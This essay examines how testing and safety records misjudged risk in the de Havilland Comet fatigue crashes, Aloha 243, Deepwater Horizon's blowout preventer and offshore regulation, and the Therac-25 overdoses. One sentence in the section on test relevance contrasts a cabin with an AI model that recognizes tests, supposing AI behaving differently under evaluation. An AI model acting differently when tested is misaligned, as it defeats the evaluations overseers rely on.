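NASA could make only a few test launches, but an aircraft maker can put a cabin through thousands of simulated flights on the ground in a few months. The British company de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, and tested its cabin to higher pressures than the rules required. A cabin burst in flight less than two years after the Comet entered service.

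### Fatigue and the pressurized cabin

Metal can break under a load it has already carried thousands of times. Small cracks grow a little with each loading, until the remaining metal is too weak. Engineers call this fatigue. The higher the stress, the fewer loadings the metal survives. Many steels last indefinitely below a certain stress, but aluminium alloys generally do not, according to the technical advisers' note in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

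Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* reports that fatigue was already known when de Havilland designed the Comet, contrary to the common story. A German engineer had published on it in 1837. But engineers at the time of the Comet still lacked good ways to work out how long a new design would last.

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, because jet engines burn less fuel there. Passengers could not breathe such thin air, so pumps kept the cabin at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. The pressure inside was then 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than outside, a difference about 50 percent greater than in other airliners. Every flight stretched the cabin's skin and let it relax again.

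The basic stress in the skin of a pressurized cylinder is easy to estimate:

stress = pressure difference × radius ÷ skin thickness

The Comet's cabin had a radius of 1.6 metres and a skin only 0.71 millimetres thick, according to *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019). The standard formula for a pressurised cylinder gives a skin stress of about 18,600 psi, less than a third of the metal's breaking strength of 65,000 psi. But stress rises sharply around windows and bolt holes, because the load has to pass around the missing metal.

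By 1951 designers knew that gusts could wear out a wing, and they were testing wings for fatigue. They worried less about cabins, which take one large load per flight.

### What de Havilland tested

British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓ *P*, where *P* is the normal pressure difference, and not to burst below 2*P*. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½ *P* and tested two large sections of it to 2*P*. The company and the Air Registration Board, which assessed British airliners, believed that a cabin that survived 2*P* would not fail from fatigue in service.

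De Havilland also loaded the front section about 30 times to pressures between *P* and 2*P*, and 2,000 times to slightly more than *P*. When the Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952, this section had survived only about a fifth as many loadings as the 10,000 flights the company planned for each aircraft. The company had not intended the 2,000 loadings as a fatigue test, but they added to its confidence.

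Soon afterwards, engineers working on military transports began to doubt that a strong cabin would necessarily last. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed a test of 15,000 loadings at 1¼ *P*, with the extra quarter to allow for differences between cabins. De Havilland loaded the same front section another 16,000 times, to about *P*. The skin cracked at the corner of a window in September, after about 18,000 loadings in all. No Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights by that summer, so the company thought it had an ample margin.

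### Elba and Naples

On 10 January 1954 a Comet known as Yoke Peter, from the last letters of its registration, broke up near the Italian island of Elba while climbing to its cruising height. All 35 people on board died. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights, and a committee listed possible causes. It considered fatigue in the wings but had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, and de Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 loadings had ruled out fatigue there. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers made changes "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", as the chairman of the Air Registration Board put it, and flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

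Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, led the investigation. His staff took a Comet from service, Yoke Uncle, which had made 1,230 pressurized flights. They enclosed its cabin in a tank, filled both with water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would leave a split that they could examine and repair. With air, the cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. The engineers also bent the wings to imitate gusts. The cabin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window after another 1,830 simulated flights, for a total of only about 3,060.

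Meanwhile the Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba, using underwater television for the first time in such work. Investigators dropped wooden models that broke up in the air to see how the pieces would fall. They eventually recovered about 70 percent of Yoke Peter. In August they received a piece of its roof that an Italian fishing boat had brought up. The fracture ran through the corners of two small windows that covered radio aerials, and experts found signs of fatigue at a nearby bolt hole. Paint marks on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still attached, so the cabin had failed first.

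The court of inquiry concluded that fatigue had burst Yoke Peter's cabin. Yoke Yoke lay too deep to recover, and the minister told Parliament that the court could not say for certain why it was lost (Hansard, 1955). The court did not find anyone negligent, because de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced that fatigue was the cause. If 3,000 flights was a typical life, he thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail after about 1,000. The Farnborough engineers answered that the lifetimes of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ at least ninefold. Tye could not suggest another cause, and he accepted that fatigue was the most probable one if investigators had ruled out all the others.

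### Why the earlier test misled

De Havilland's test section lasted about 14 times as long as Yoke Peter. It had also experienced a much higher pressure.

| Cabin | Highest pressure before its failure or loss | Pressurizations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front test section | 16.5 psi (2*P*) | About 18,000 | Cracked in the test |
| Yoke Uncle | 11 psi (1⅓ *P*) | About 3,060 | Split in the tank |
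| Yoke Peter | 11 psi (1⅓ *P*) | 1,290 | Burst near Elba |
| Yoke Yoke | 11 psi (1⅓ *P*) | 900 | Lost near Naples, probably for the same reason |

Before its tests, de Havilland had estimated an average stress of 28,000 psi near the window corners. Measurements on Yoke Uncle later indicated about 43,000 psi at the edge. Doubling the pressure would raise this to 86,000 psi, far above the metal's breaking strength. The test section had survived that pressure because the metal at the corner stretched permanently instead of breaking, and the surrounding skin took more of the load. When the pressure came off, the skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal.

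Suppose, for simplicity, that the metal stretches permanently at 60,000 psi and cannot carry more. As the pressure falls from 2*P* to zero, the stress at the corner drops by 86,000 psi, which leaves the metal under 26,000 psi of compression. The next normal flight adds 43,000 psi, so the stress peaks at only 17,000 psi. Cracks grow mainly when tension pulls them open, so this corner would last much longer than one that had never been loaded to 2*P*. The airliners' own pressure tests would not have given them this protection, because at 1⅓ *P* the stress reaches only about 57,000 psi, too little to stretch the metal permanently.

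The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the reuse of the test section the "significant misstep". The court more cautiously considered the overload at least a partial explanation. It also noted that the test section had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which could have changed the stresses there. De Havilland's chief structural engineer had known that the overload might lengthen the section's life, but he thought 18,000 loadings left enough margin.

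Even without the overload, testing one cabin would have been weak evidence of how long others would last. If the fatigue lives of identical cabins can differ ninefold, one that lasts 18,000 flights may be among the strongest, and the weakest may fail after 2,000. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

### Were square windows to blame?

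The popular explanation for the Comet accidents, that the aircraft had square windows, is partly right. Stress builds up at the corners of such windows, and de Havilland's own test section cracked at a window corner. The FAA also attributes the high stresses to "squarish" windows. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) studied similar cracks in another Comet cabin in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*.

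The court thought the fracture in Yoke Peter probably began at a bolt hole beside one of the aerial windows in the roof, not at a passenger window. It blamed high stress around openings in general, made worse by details such as bolt holes. Withey later examined a replica of the fracture surface under an electron microscope and found a probable starter crack at the hole. He thinks the crack dated from manufacture and that the bolt head hid it. From the growth of cracks in the tank tests, he calculated that Yoke Peter would fail after 1,272 flights; it actually failed after 1,290. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since cabins vary so much, but it shows that a tiny flaw could plausibly have caused the accident. Rounder windows alone would have left the flaw in place. De Havilland proposed a thicker skin as well as redesigned windows.

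### From safe life to damage tolerance

The Comet had a safe-life design, meaning its parts were supposed to last a set number of flights without serious cracks, after which the operator would repair or replace them. The accidents disproved the belief that a cabin strong enough for twice its normal pressure would also be durable, and showed how wrong a predicted life could be. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, explain that reliable safe-life limits would have required retiring major parts too early to be economical.

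In the late 1950s manufacturers turned to fail-safe design, in which a structure can still carry its loads with a large, easily visible crack or one broken part because neighbouring parts take over. The Comet lacked straps that could have stopped a crack from running along the weakest line of its cabin. Landing gear is hard to design this way, so it still has safe-life limits.

Boeing designed its 707 to be fail-safe, with backup structure to carry the load if one part failed. In 1977 an old 707 lost its tailplane and crashed at Lusaka, Zambia, after fatigue broke a spar, one of the tailplane's main beams. The accident undermined the belief that fail-safe structure would keep protecting an aircraft as it aged, because backup structure helps only if someone finds the first failure before the backup fails too.

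Regulators responded with damage tolerance, which the US Air Force had already adopted after an undetected flaw cost an F-111 its wing in 1969. Designers assume that cracks are present, calculate how fast they will grow and schedule inspections to find them in time. A formula that researchers published in 1963 makes this possible:

crack growth per flight = *A* × (stress range × √(π × crack length))^*m*

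*A* and *m* depend on the metal. Withey estimated *m* at about 5 for the Comet's skin, so a crack four times as long would grow 32 times as fast. A crack can therefore stay tiny for most of an aircraft's life and then quickly become dangerous.

Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from a detectable size to a dangerous one. If mechanics inspect every 4,000 flights, they have three chances to find it. If each inspection misses one crack in ten, all three will miss one in 1,000, as long as the misses are independent. They may not be, because a crack hidden from one mechanic may also be hidden from the next.

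### Aloha Airlines 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death, but the pilots managed to land.

As Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, engineers had expected cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. If the skin tore, metal straps were supposed to turn the crack so that a single ten-inch panel flapped open and safely released the pressure. The design also allowed for a 40-inch tear across two panels, based on the damage a broken engine blade might do. But salt water had entered the joints between sheets of skin, corroding the sheets and forcing them apart. This put more stress on the rivets and started cracks at many of them.

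The accident showed that a crack would not always grow through otherwise sound metal, as had been believed. The straps could not contain a tear when the metal ahead of it had already cracked in many places. Wanhill and colleagues report that the accident drew attention to this "widespread fatigue damage" in old aircraft and to the need to control corrosion.

American investigators criticized the airline's maintenance, but the airline replied that it had met all official requirements. Downer argues that some accidents result from reasonable, well-supported beliefs that turn out to be false. Better inspections might have saved this aircraft, but poor maintenance does not explain why the design failed, because the straps were there in case inspectors missed something.

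### The problem of relevance

A test shows what will happen in use only if it resembles use in every way that matters. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, calls this the problem of relevance. Any test differs from real use in endless ways, and engineers have to judge which differences they can ignore. De Havilland judged that the previous overload of its test cabin didn't matter much. The Farnborough tank test left out engine vibration and the jolts of take-off and landing. To allow for these, a Farnborough engineer suggested that 3,060 flights in the test might equal about 2,500 in service. A cabin, unlike an AI model that recognizes tests, behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

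Bird-strike tests raise the same problem. Before certification, a manufacturer fires dead birds from a compressed-air gun into an engine running on a stand. Depending on the birds' size and number, the engine must either keep producing most of its thrust or fail without endangering the aircraft. Someone has to choose the birds' weight, number and speed, and which part of the engine they hit. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 leaving New York flew into a flock of Canada geese, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The geese were heavier than the birds in the engine's certification tests, and testing engines one at a time cannot show how likely a flock is to disable two at once.

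Defenders of engineering reply that tests only have to be useful, not perfect. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and accepts that modern airliners have turned out about as reliable as regulators predicted. The tests improved as accidents exposed their weaknesses. After the Comet accidents, British regulators planned to require at least two airframes of each new type for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. At first, fail-safe designs did not need full-scale tests, and later some could skip them because they resembled types already tested. According to Wanhill and colleagues, new designs and modified versions must now undergo full-scale tests.

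This account explains well how airliners became safe, but it does not show that the early tests were adequate. The first corrections came only after 56 people had died near Elba and Naples. Later lessons remained useful partly because manufacturers changed their designs only gradually.

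## Evidence from a record without disasters: deepwater drilling and Deepwater Horizon

Oil companies never staged a real blowout on the deep seabed to see whether their equipment would stop it, as engineers could pressurize an aircraft cabin on the ground until it burst. Their evidence of safety was largely that few offshore wells had ended in disaster. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and the well flowed for 87 days.

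### Mud, cement and the blowout preventer

Oil and gas in a deep reservoir are under enormous pressure. During drilling, the crew holds them back with mud, a heavy fluid that they pump down the drill pipe and that returns through the space around it. The column of mud presses on the bottom of the well:

pressure in psi = 0.052 × mud weight in pounds per gallon × depth in feet

The Macondo reservoir lay about 18,000 feet below the surface at a pressure of roughly 11,900 psi. Drilling mud weighing 14 pounds per gallon exerted about 13,100 psi at that depth. If the mud is too light, oil or gas enters the well, which drillers call a kick, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away.

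The crew also lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement around it to block the path from the reservoir. If mud and cement both fail, the last defence is the blowout preventer, which at Macondo was a 53-foot stack of valves on top of the well. According to *Stopping the Spill*, a staff paper for the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, it had two rubber rings that could squeeze shut around the pipe and five pairs of closing devices called rams. Only one of these, the blind shear ram, could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well completely.

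Controlling a well is harder when the wellhead lies 1,500 metres (5,000 feet) down. Only remotely operated vehicles can reach it. Seawater weighs less than rock, so the rock below is easier to crack and the range of safe drilling mud weights is narrower. A mile-long pipe called the riser connects the blowout preventer to the rig, and once gas has entered the riser, the preventer can no longer hold it back. Methane and cold water at high pressure also form hydrates, an icy slush that clogs equipment.

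### The move into deep water

In 1978, Shell installed a platform in about 1,000 feet of water in the Gulf, and in 1994 it began producing oil from a platform in 2,860 feet. By 2009, wells in more than 1,000 feet of water supplied about 80 percent of the Gulf's oil. On 2 April 2010, two days after proposing to open more of the coast to drilling, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills".

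The National Commission, which Obama appointed after the accident, concluded in 2011 that investment in safety and containment had not kept pace with the move into deep water. Without major crises, and with remarkable profits to be made, the industry had "succumbed to a false sense of security".

The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job, and managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board on the day of the blowout to mark the achievement. But such a record mostly reflects injuries like falls and crushed fingers. A crew can become very good at avoiding those without getting any better at noticing a kick, an unplanned flow of fluid or gas into the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists safety indicators among the key issues in the accident.

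A lack of blowouts also provides little evidence about how reliable the blowout preventer is, because crews rarely need it in an emergency. Suppose crews lose control of one well in 1,000 and the preventer then fails half the time. A company drilling 700 wells still has about a 70 percent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with about 99 percent if the preventer fails only one time in 100. A record without disasters is likely in both cases, so it can't show which preventer the company has.

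### What people knew before 2010

Better evidence was available than deepwater drilling's safety record, and much of it was discouraging. In June 1979 the Ixtoc I well blew out in about 50 metres of water off Mexico. Its blowout preventer could not cut the thick-walled pipe inside it at the time. Pemex, the state oil company, lowered a steel cone over the leak and pumped in mud and metal balls, but neither stopped the flow. It regained control only in March 1980, after drilling relief wells to reach the damaged one deep underground. By then the well had released roughly 3 million barrels of oil. BP later tried versions of all these methods after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, in water 30 times as deep.

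In 2002 the consultancy West Engineering Services reported to the American regulator, the Minerals Management Service, on 14 newly built rigs. Nobody had tested whether the shear rams on seven of them could cut the drill pipe in use. When the consultants allowed for conditions on the seabed, only three of the 14 rigs had rams that had been shown to cut the pipe, which they called a "grim snapshot". The regulator then began requiring operators to show that their rams could cut the pipe. The official who reviewed BP's drilling application for Macondo later testified that he had not asked for this proof.

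In a 2009 study for Transocean, the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas examined how preventers had performed in emergencies. Among some 15,000 wells drilled off North America and in the North Sea, it found 11 cases in which a deepwater crew had lost control of the well and activated the preventer. The crews regained control in only six. Eleven cases are too few to give a precise failure rate, but enough to rule out a very low one. If preventers failed one time in ten, the chance of five or more failures in 11 attempts would be about 0.3 percent.

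In its exploration plan for Macondo, BP called a spill unlikely. It also gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, well over double the rate of the actual spill, and certified that it could respond as far as practicable. The regulator exempted the plan from a detailed environmental review, as it routinely did for plans in that part of the Gulf.

BP's spill response plan ran to more than 500 pages and mistakenly listed walruses among the Gulf's wildlife. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) summarizes the plan's provisions for stopping a deepwater blowout at the source as three steps: use underwater vehicles to close the blowout preventer, drill a relief well and assemble a team of experts. A relief well could take about three months. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, testified that the company had ranked such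 a blowout among its highest risks. The court nevertheless found that the plan met the regulations and followed normal industry practice.

### The blowout

By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well, which another vessel would bring into production. They had pumped cement to the bottom the night before. To check the seal, they lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for any flow. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi, a sign that the cement was leaking. The crew explained the reading away, partly because a second line showed no flow, and accepted the test as successful.

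They then replaced more of the mud with seawater, which weighs about 8.6 pounds per gallon. The plan was to do this down to about 8,400 feet. By the formula above, seawater to that depth lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well to about 10,700 psi, less than the pressure in the reservoir. From then on, only the cement could keep the oil in place.

It did not hold, and the crew failed to notice the kick until oil and gas were already in the riser. The gas exploded, and the rig sank two days later. Besides the 11 dead, 17 people were seriously injured, and nearly 100 others escaped, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*.

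Investigators agree that the blind shear ram could not cut the drill pipe cleanly because the pipe had bent inside the preventer. They had assumed that it bent days into the blowout, but Drilling Contractor reports that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board placed the buckling in the first minutes. The board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) attributes the failure to a kind of buckling of which the industry remained largely unaware. Hart Energy's *CSB applies new term to explain Macondo drillpipe buckling* explains the cause, which the board calls "effective compression". When the pressure inside a pipe is much higher than outside, the pipe can buckle as if something were pushing on its ends. In a pipe with an inner diameter of 4.8 inches, each extra 1,000 psi has the effect of about 18,000 pounds of compression.

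If the board is right, the emergency that made the preventer necessary also disabled it. A workshop test on a straight pipe could not have revealed this, but ordinary maintenance could have revealed other faults. Both of the preventer's control units had wiring errors. In one, the error had drained a battery, and the unit did not work. The other probably worked only because a dead battery happened to cancel out the error.

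### Eighty-seven days

BP and Transocean first sent underwater vehicles to close the preventer. For nearly ten days the engineers pumped hydraulic fluid into a control panel that they believed operated one of the main rams. But Transocean had changed the plumbing without properly recording the change, and the panel operated a ram meant only for tests. By 7 May BP had essentially given up on the preventer.

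Engineers next lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the larger leak, at the end of the broken riser, to funnel the oil to a ship. They had planned to prevent hydrates by pumping warm water into the dome once it was in place, but hydrates formed while they were still manoeuvring it. The slush blocked the opening and made the dome float upward. From 16 May, a narrow tube worked better because it reached far enough into the riser to draw in oil and gas without seawater. It collected about 22,000 barrels in nine days, a small part of the flow.

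On 26 May BP began a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the preventer to force the oil back down. Over three days it pumped up to 80 barrels a minute and added "junk shots" of rubber and golf balls to clog the gaps. Hayward had publicly put the chance of success at 60 to 70 percent. But BP's head of engineering told the National Commission's staff that the planned pumping was unlikely to work if the well was flowing at more than 15,000 barrels a day, and the government later estimated the flow at about 60,000. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021), drawing on an analysis from Louisiana State University, says the top kill failed because BP's pumping rate and mud weight produced too little pressure.

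BP told officials that its best estimate of the flow was 5,000 barrels a day, although its internal figures were much higher. It later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress. The court was not persuaded that the low estimate had delayed capping the well, because government scientists had never trusted BP's figure.

The top kill did cause a delay in another way. BP thought the mud had probably escaped through safety disks in the casing, which were designed to burst under pressure. If so, closing the well might push oil sideways into the rock and up through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. Government scientists doubted the theory but could not rule it out, so for several weeks responders focused on collecting oil. On 3 June BP fitted a loose cap, the "top hat", over the cut-off riser and injected methanol to prevent hydrates. Together, the cap and a second vessel could handle about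 25,000 barrels a day, and oil continued to escape.

A capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer with three rams, finally stopped the flow. It succeeded where the other devices had failed because it sealed tightly and did not have to push against the flow. Oil passed through the open stack while underwater vehicles bolted it on, and engineers then closed it. They had rehearsed the installation on land. Scientists had calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the seabed, so engineers would have time to reopen the stack if the casing leaked. The stack's pressure gauges were accurate to 2 psi, compared with 400 psi for the gauge on the old preventer.

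BP closed the stack on 15 July. The pressure levelled off at a lower level than engineers had hoped, which could have meant a leak. Overnight a government hydrologist, Paul Hsieh, built a model showing that a partly emptied reservoir would explain the reading, and the stack stayed shut. Because the oil was no longer moving, crews could fill the well with mud on 3 August by pumping at a much lower rate, according to IADC's *The Static Kill and the Death of the Macondo Well*. In September a relief well reached the bottom of the blown-out well, which crews then sealed with cement.

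No meter had measured the flow. Government experts estimated the total at about 5 million barrels, and BP estimated it at 3.26 million. The court settled on 4.0 million, of which 3.19 million entered the Gulf and ships collected the rest. It also found that BP could have built a capping stack beforehand with existing technology, and that having one would have saved time. The other parties argued that a ready-made stack could have closed the well within 24 days. That may be optimistic, because the fear that disks in the well had burst would have applied to an early closure too.

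### American rules after Macondo

Four large oil companies announced the Marine Well Containment Company in July 2010, and a group of smaller producers formed a second containment company. Both keep capping stacks and collection equipment ready, and the regulator made access to such equipment a condition for drilling in deep water. In a 2012 exercise, the regulator had one company lower a stack to the seabed in nearly 7,000 feet of water. The exercise is much stronger evidence than a written plan that a deepwater blowout can be contained, although it did not involve a flowing well.

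In October 2010 the government also made safety management systems compulsory offshore. Operators must analyse hazards, control changes to their procedures and undergo audits, but they do not have to convince the regulator that an operation is safe before it starts.

The government also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both sold drilling leases and policed safety. One of its successors, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), issued a rule on blowout preventers and well control in 2016. The rule required two shear rams in subsea preventers and a way to centre the pipe for cutting, among many other things. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* follows what happened next:

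- **2019:** The first Trump administration relaxed parts of the rule. According to BSEE's *Regulatory Reform*, the aim was to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping drilling safe. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the agency had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule.
- **2023:** The Biden administration tightened some of these parts again. Operators had to start investigating a preventer failure within 90 days and to send the agency the qualifications of the outside experts who checked their equipment.
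- **2026:** In February the second Trump administration proposed allowing 120 days and requiring operators to supply the qualifications only on request.

The 2026 proposal would leave most of the 2016 rule's engineering requirements in place, but it concerns reports of failed valves and batteries. These reports are valuable because they show how reliable blowout preventers are before a blowout happens.

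The Interior Department's reorganization in July 2026 may matter more. It merged leasing and safety enforcement into a single bureau, the Marine Minerals Administration. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators had warned that recombining the agencies could weaken oversight. The department has also proposed changing its requirements for containment equipment and relief rigs in the Arctic, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department proposes updates to Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*.

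### Britain after Piper Alpha

Britain had changed its approach two decades earlier, after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. On 6 July 1988 workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked from the temporary cover and exploded. The walls around the equipment could resist fire but not a blast, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines.

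A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. The judge Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". He recommended that operators make the argument for safety themselves, and that the Health and Safety Executive take over safety regulation from the energy department, which also promoted oil production. Regulations of 1992 required every offshore installation to have a safety case accepted by the regulator, in which the operator identified what could cause a major accident and showed that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. From 1996 an independent examiner also had to review the design of each well and any important changes to it.

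### Would a safety case have prevented Macondo?

The National Commission and the Chemical Safety Board both recommended that the United States move toward the British approach. Supporters point out that American rules neither required the pressure test that the crew misread nor explained how to interpret it. BP repeatedly changed its plan for leaving the well in the last days before the blowout, and a British examiner would have been required to review important changes. A safety case would also have had to justify trusting the blowout preventer, and independent checks of that justification might well have found the device's wiring errors and dead batteries.

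Supporters also cite the industry's death rates. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as for those in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. But falls and transport accidents caused many of those deaths, so the comparison is better evidence about everyday safety than about blowouts.

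Sceptics can point to a near miss in Britain. In December 2009 the crew of another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711, tested a barrier in a North Sea well, judged it sound and replaced the drilling mud with seawater. Oil and gas came up the well, as they would at Macondo four months later, but on the Sedco 711 the blowout preventer worked. Australia also required offshore safety cases when its Montara well blew out in August 2009 and leaked for more than ten weeks, although a different regulator, outside the safety case system, oversaw the well's design.

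A safety case is also limited by what its writers and reviewers know. If the industry did not know that pipe could buckle in the first minutes of a blowout, BP's argument for the preventer would probably have left that out. American officials would have struggled to challenge it. One told the National Commission's staff that he could count on one hand the colleagues he would trust with key decisions in such an emergency. His agency had approved a 500-page spill plan that contained almost nothing about stopping a deepwater blowout, and it might have accepted a safety case just as easily.

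The British system would probably have made the accident less likely, mainly through independent checks of the blowout preventer and the well plan, but the accident could still have happened. The system probably would not have shortened the spill, because British operators, who had been writing safety cases for 18 years by then, also had no capping stack ready for a deepwater blowout. They finished building one in 2011.

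## Evidence from accident reports: the Therac-25 and safety-critical software

Ordinary maintenance could have revealed the wiring errors in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer. A mistake in a computer program is harder to find, because software doesn't wear out, and the program may work well for years until someone presses certain keys at a certain speed. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses. Hospitals saw the burns from the start, but nobody could explain how the machine had caused any of them until ten months after the first overdose, when five patients had been injured.

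There was never an official investigation. Most public knowledge of the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by Leveson and Turner (1993), who worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

### From interlocks to software

A medical accelerator produces a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration and the electrons treat the patient directly. For deeper tumours, the beam hits a target that produces X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*. The Therac-25 carried the equipment for both treatments on a turntable. A third turntable position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient while the beam was off. If the beam came on at X-ray strength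 with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built the earlier Therac-20 with a French partner. The Therac-20 was based on an older machine that worked without a computer, and adding one only made it more convenient to use. It kept its interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state, and had separate circuits to monitor the beam. For the Therac-25, which became available in late 1982, AECL decided not to duplicate all this hardware and relied on software for many of the checks.

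One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts from earlier machines and leaving little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

In March 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree. The analysts left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. But programming errors are present from the first day and can cause failures without any wear. The analysts assigned a probability of 10^−11 to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10^−9 to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

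The second figure implies that such an event should never have happened. Even if it was a probability per hour, and all eleven Therac-25s had run day and night for four years, the chance of a single case would have been about one in 650. The analysts apparently counted only hardware failures, and their figure may have been right for those, but it did not cover the way the machine failed.

### Six overdoses

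A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. For these beams, a rad is about the same as a rem. The doses below are later estimates, and Leveson and Turner warn that nobody can determine them exactly.

| Date and place | Dose and injury | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 rads, once or twice. The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm. | Told the hospital's physicist that the suspected fault was impossible. Did not investigate, even after she sued. |
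| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer in November, but would have needed a new hip. | Blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, and modified it. |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Dose unknown. The patient had a striped burn on her hip and later needed skin grafts. | Wrote that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the burn. |
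| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads. The patient became paralysed and died five months later. | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault. |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 rads. The patient died of brain injuries within three weeks. | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist had explained how. |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads instead of 86. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April. | Checked the hardware for a week, then found a second software fault. |

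### The editing fault

The Tyler overdoses came from a race condition, an error in which two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which finishes first. The March accident happened in these steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded the prescription as complete.
2. One part of the program looked up the settings for an X-ray beam and began adjusting the machine's steering magnets, which took about eight seconds.
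3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom. The program should have checked for changes throughout, but a coding error limited the check to the first of several magnet adjustments.
4. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready". The operator turned on the beam, which still had its X-ray settings.

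The beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so the display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had ordered. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and a "treatment pause", which she could override with one key. Such pauses were routine. At another clinic, a therapist counted about 40 malfunctions on some days. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient. She pressed the key, and the beam hit the patient again, who was already getting up to find help.

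After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared only if they edited quickly. An engineer at AECL could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. Practised operators, who typed quickly, were therefore more likely to trigger an overdose than testers who worked carefully.

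### The counter that rolled over

The second Yakima overdose, in 1987, had a different cause. Before each treatment, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready. The program checked the turntable only if a certain variable was not zero, and each run of the routine added one to that variable. But the variable was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

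The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command at the moment the variable was zero, and the beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path. That position had no instrument to measure the dose, so the console displayed no dose.

Even if each use of the command had a 1 in 256 chance of triggering the fault, a tester who tried the command 100 times would miss the fault about two times in three ((255/256)^100 ≈ 0.68). AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed number instead of adding one to it.

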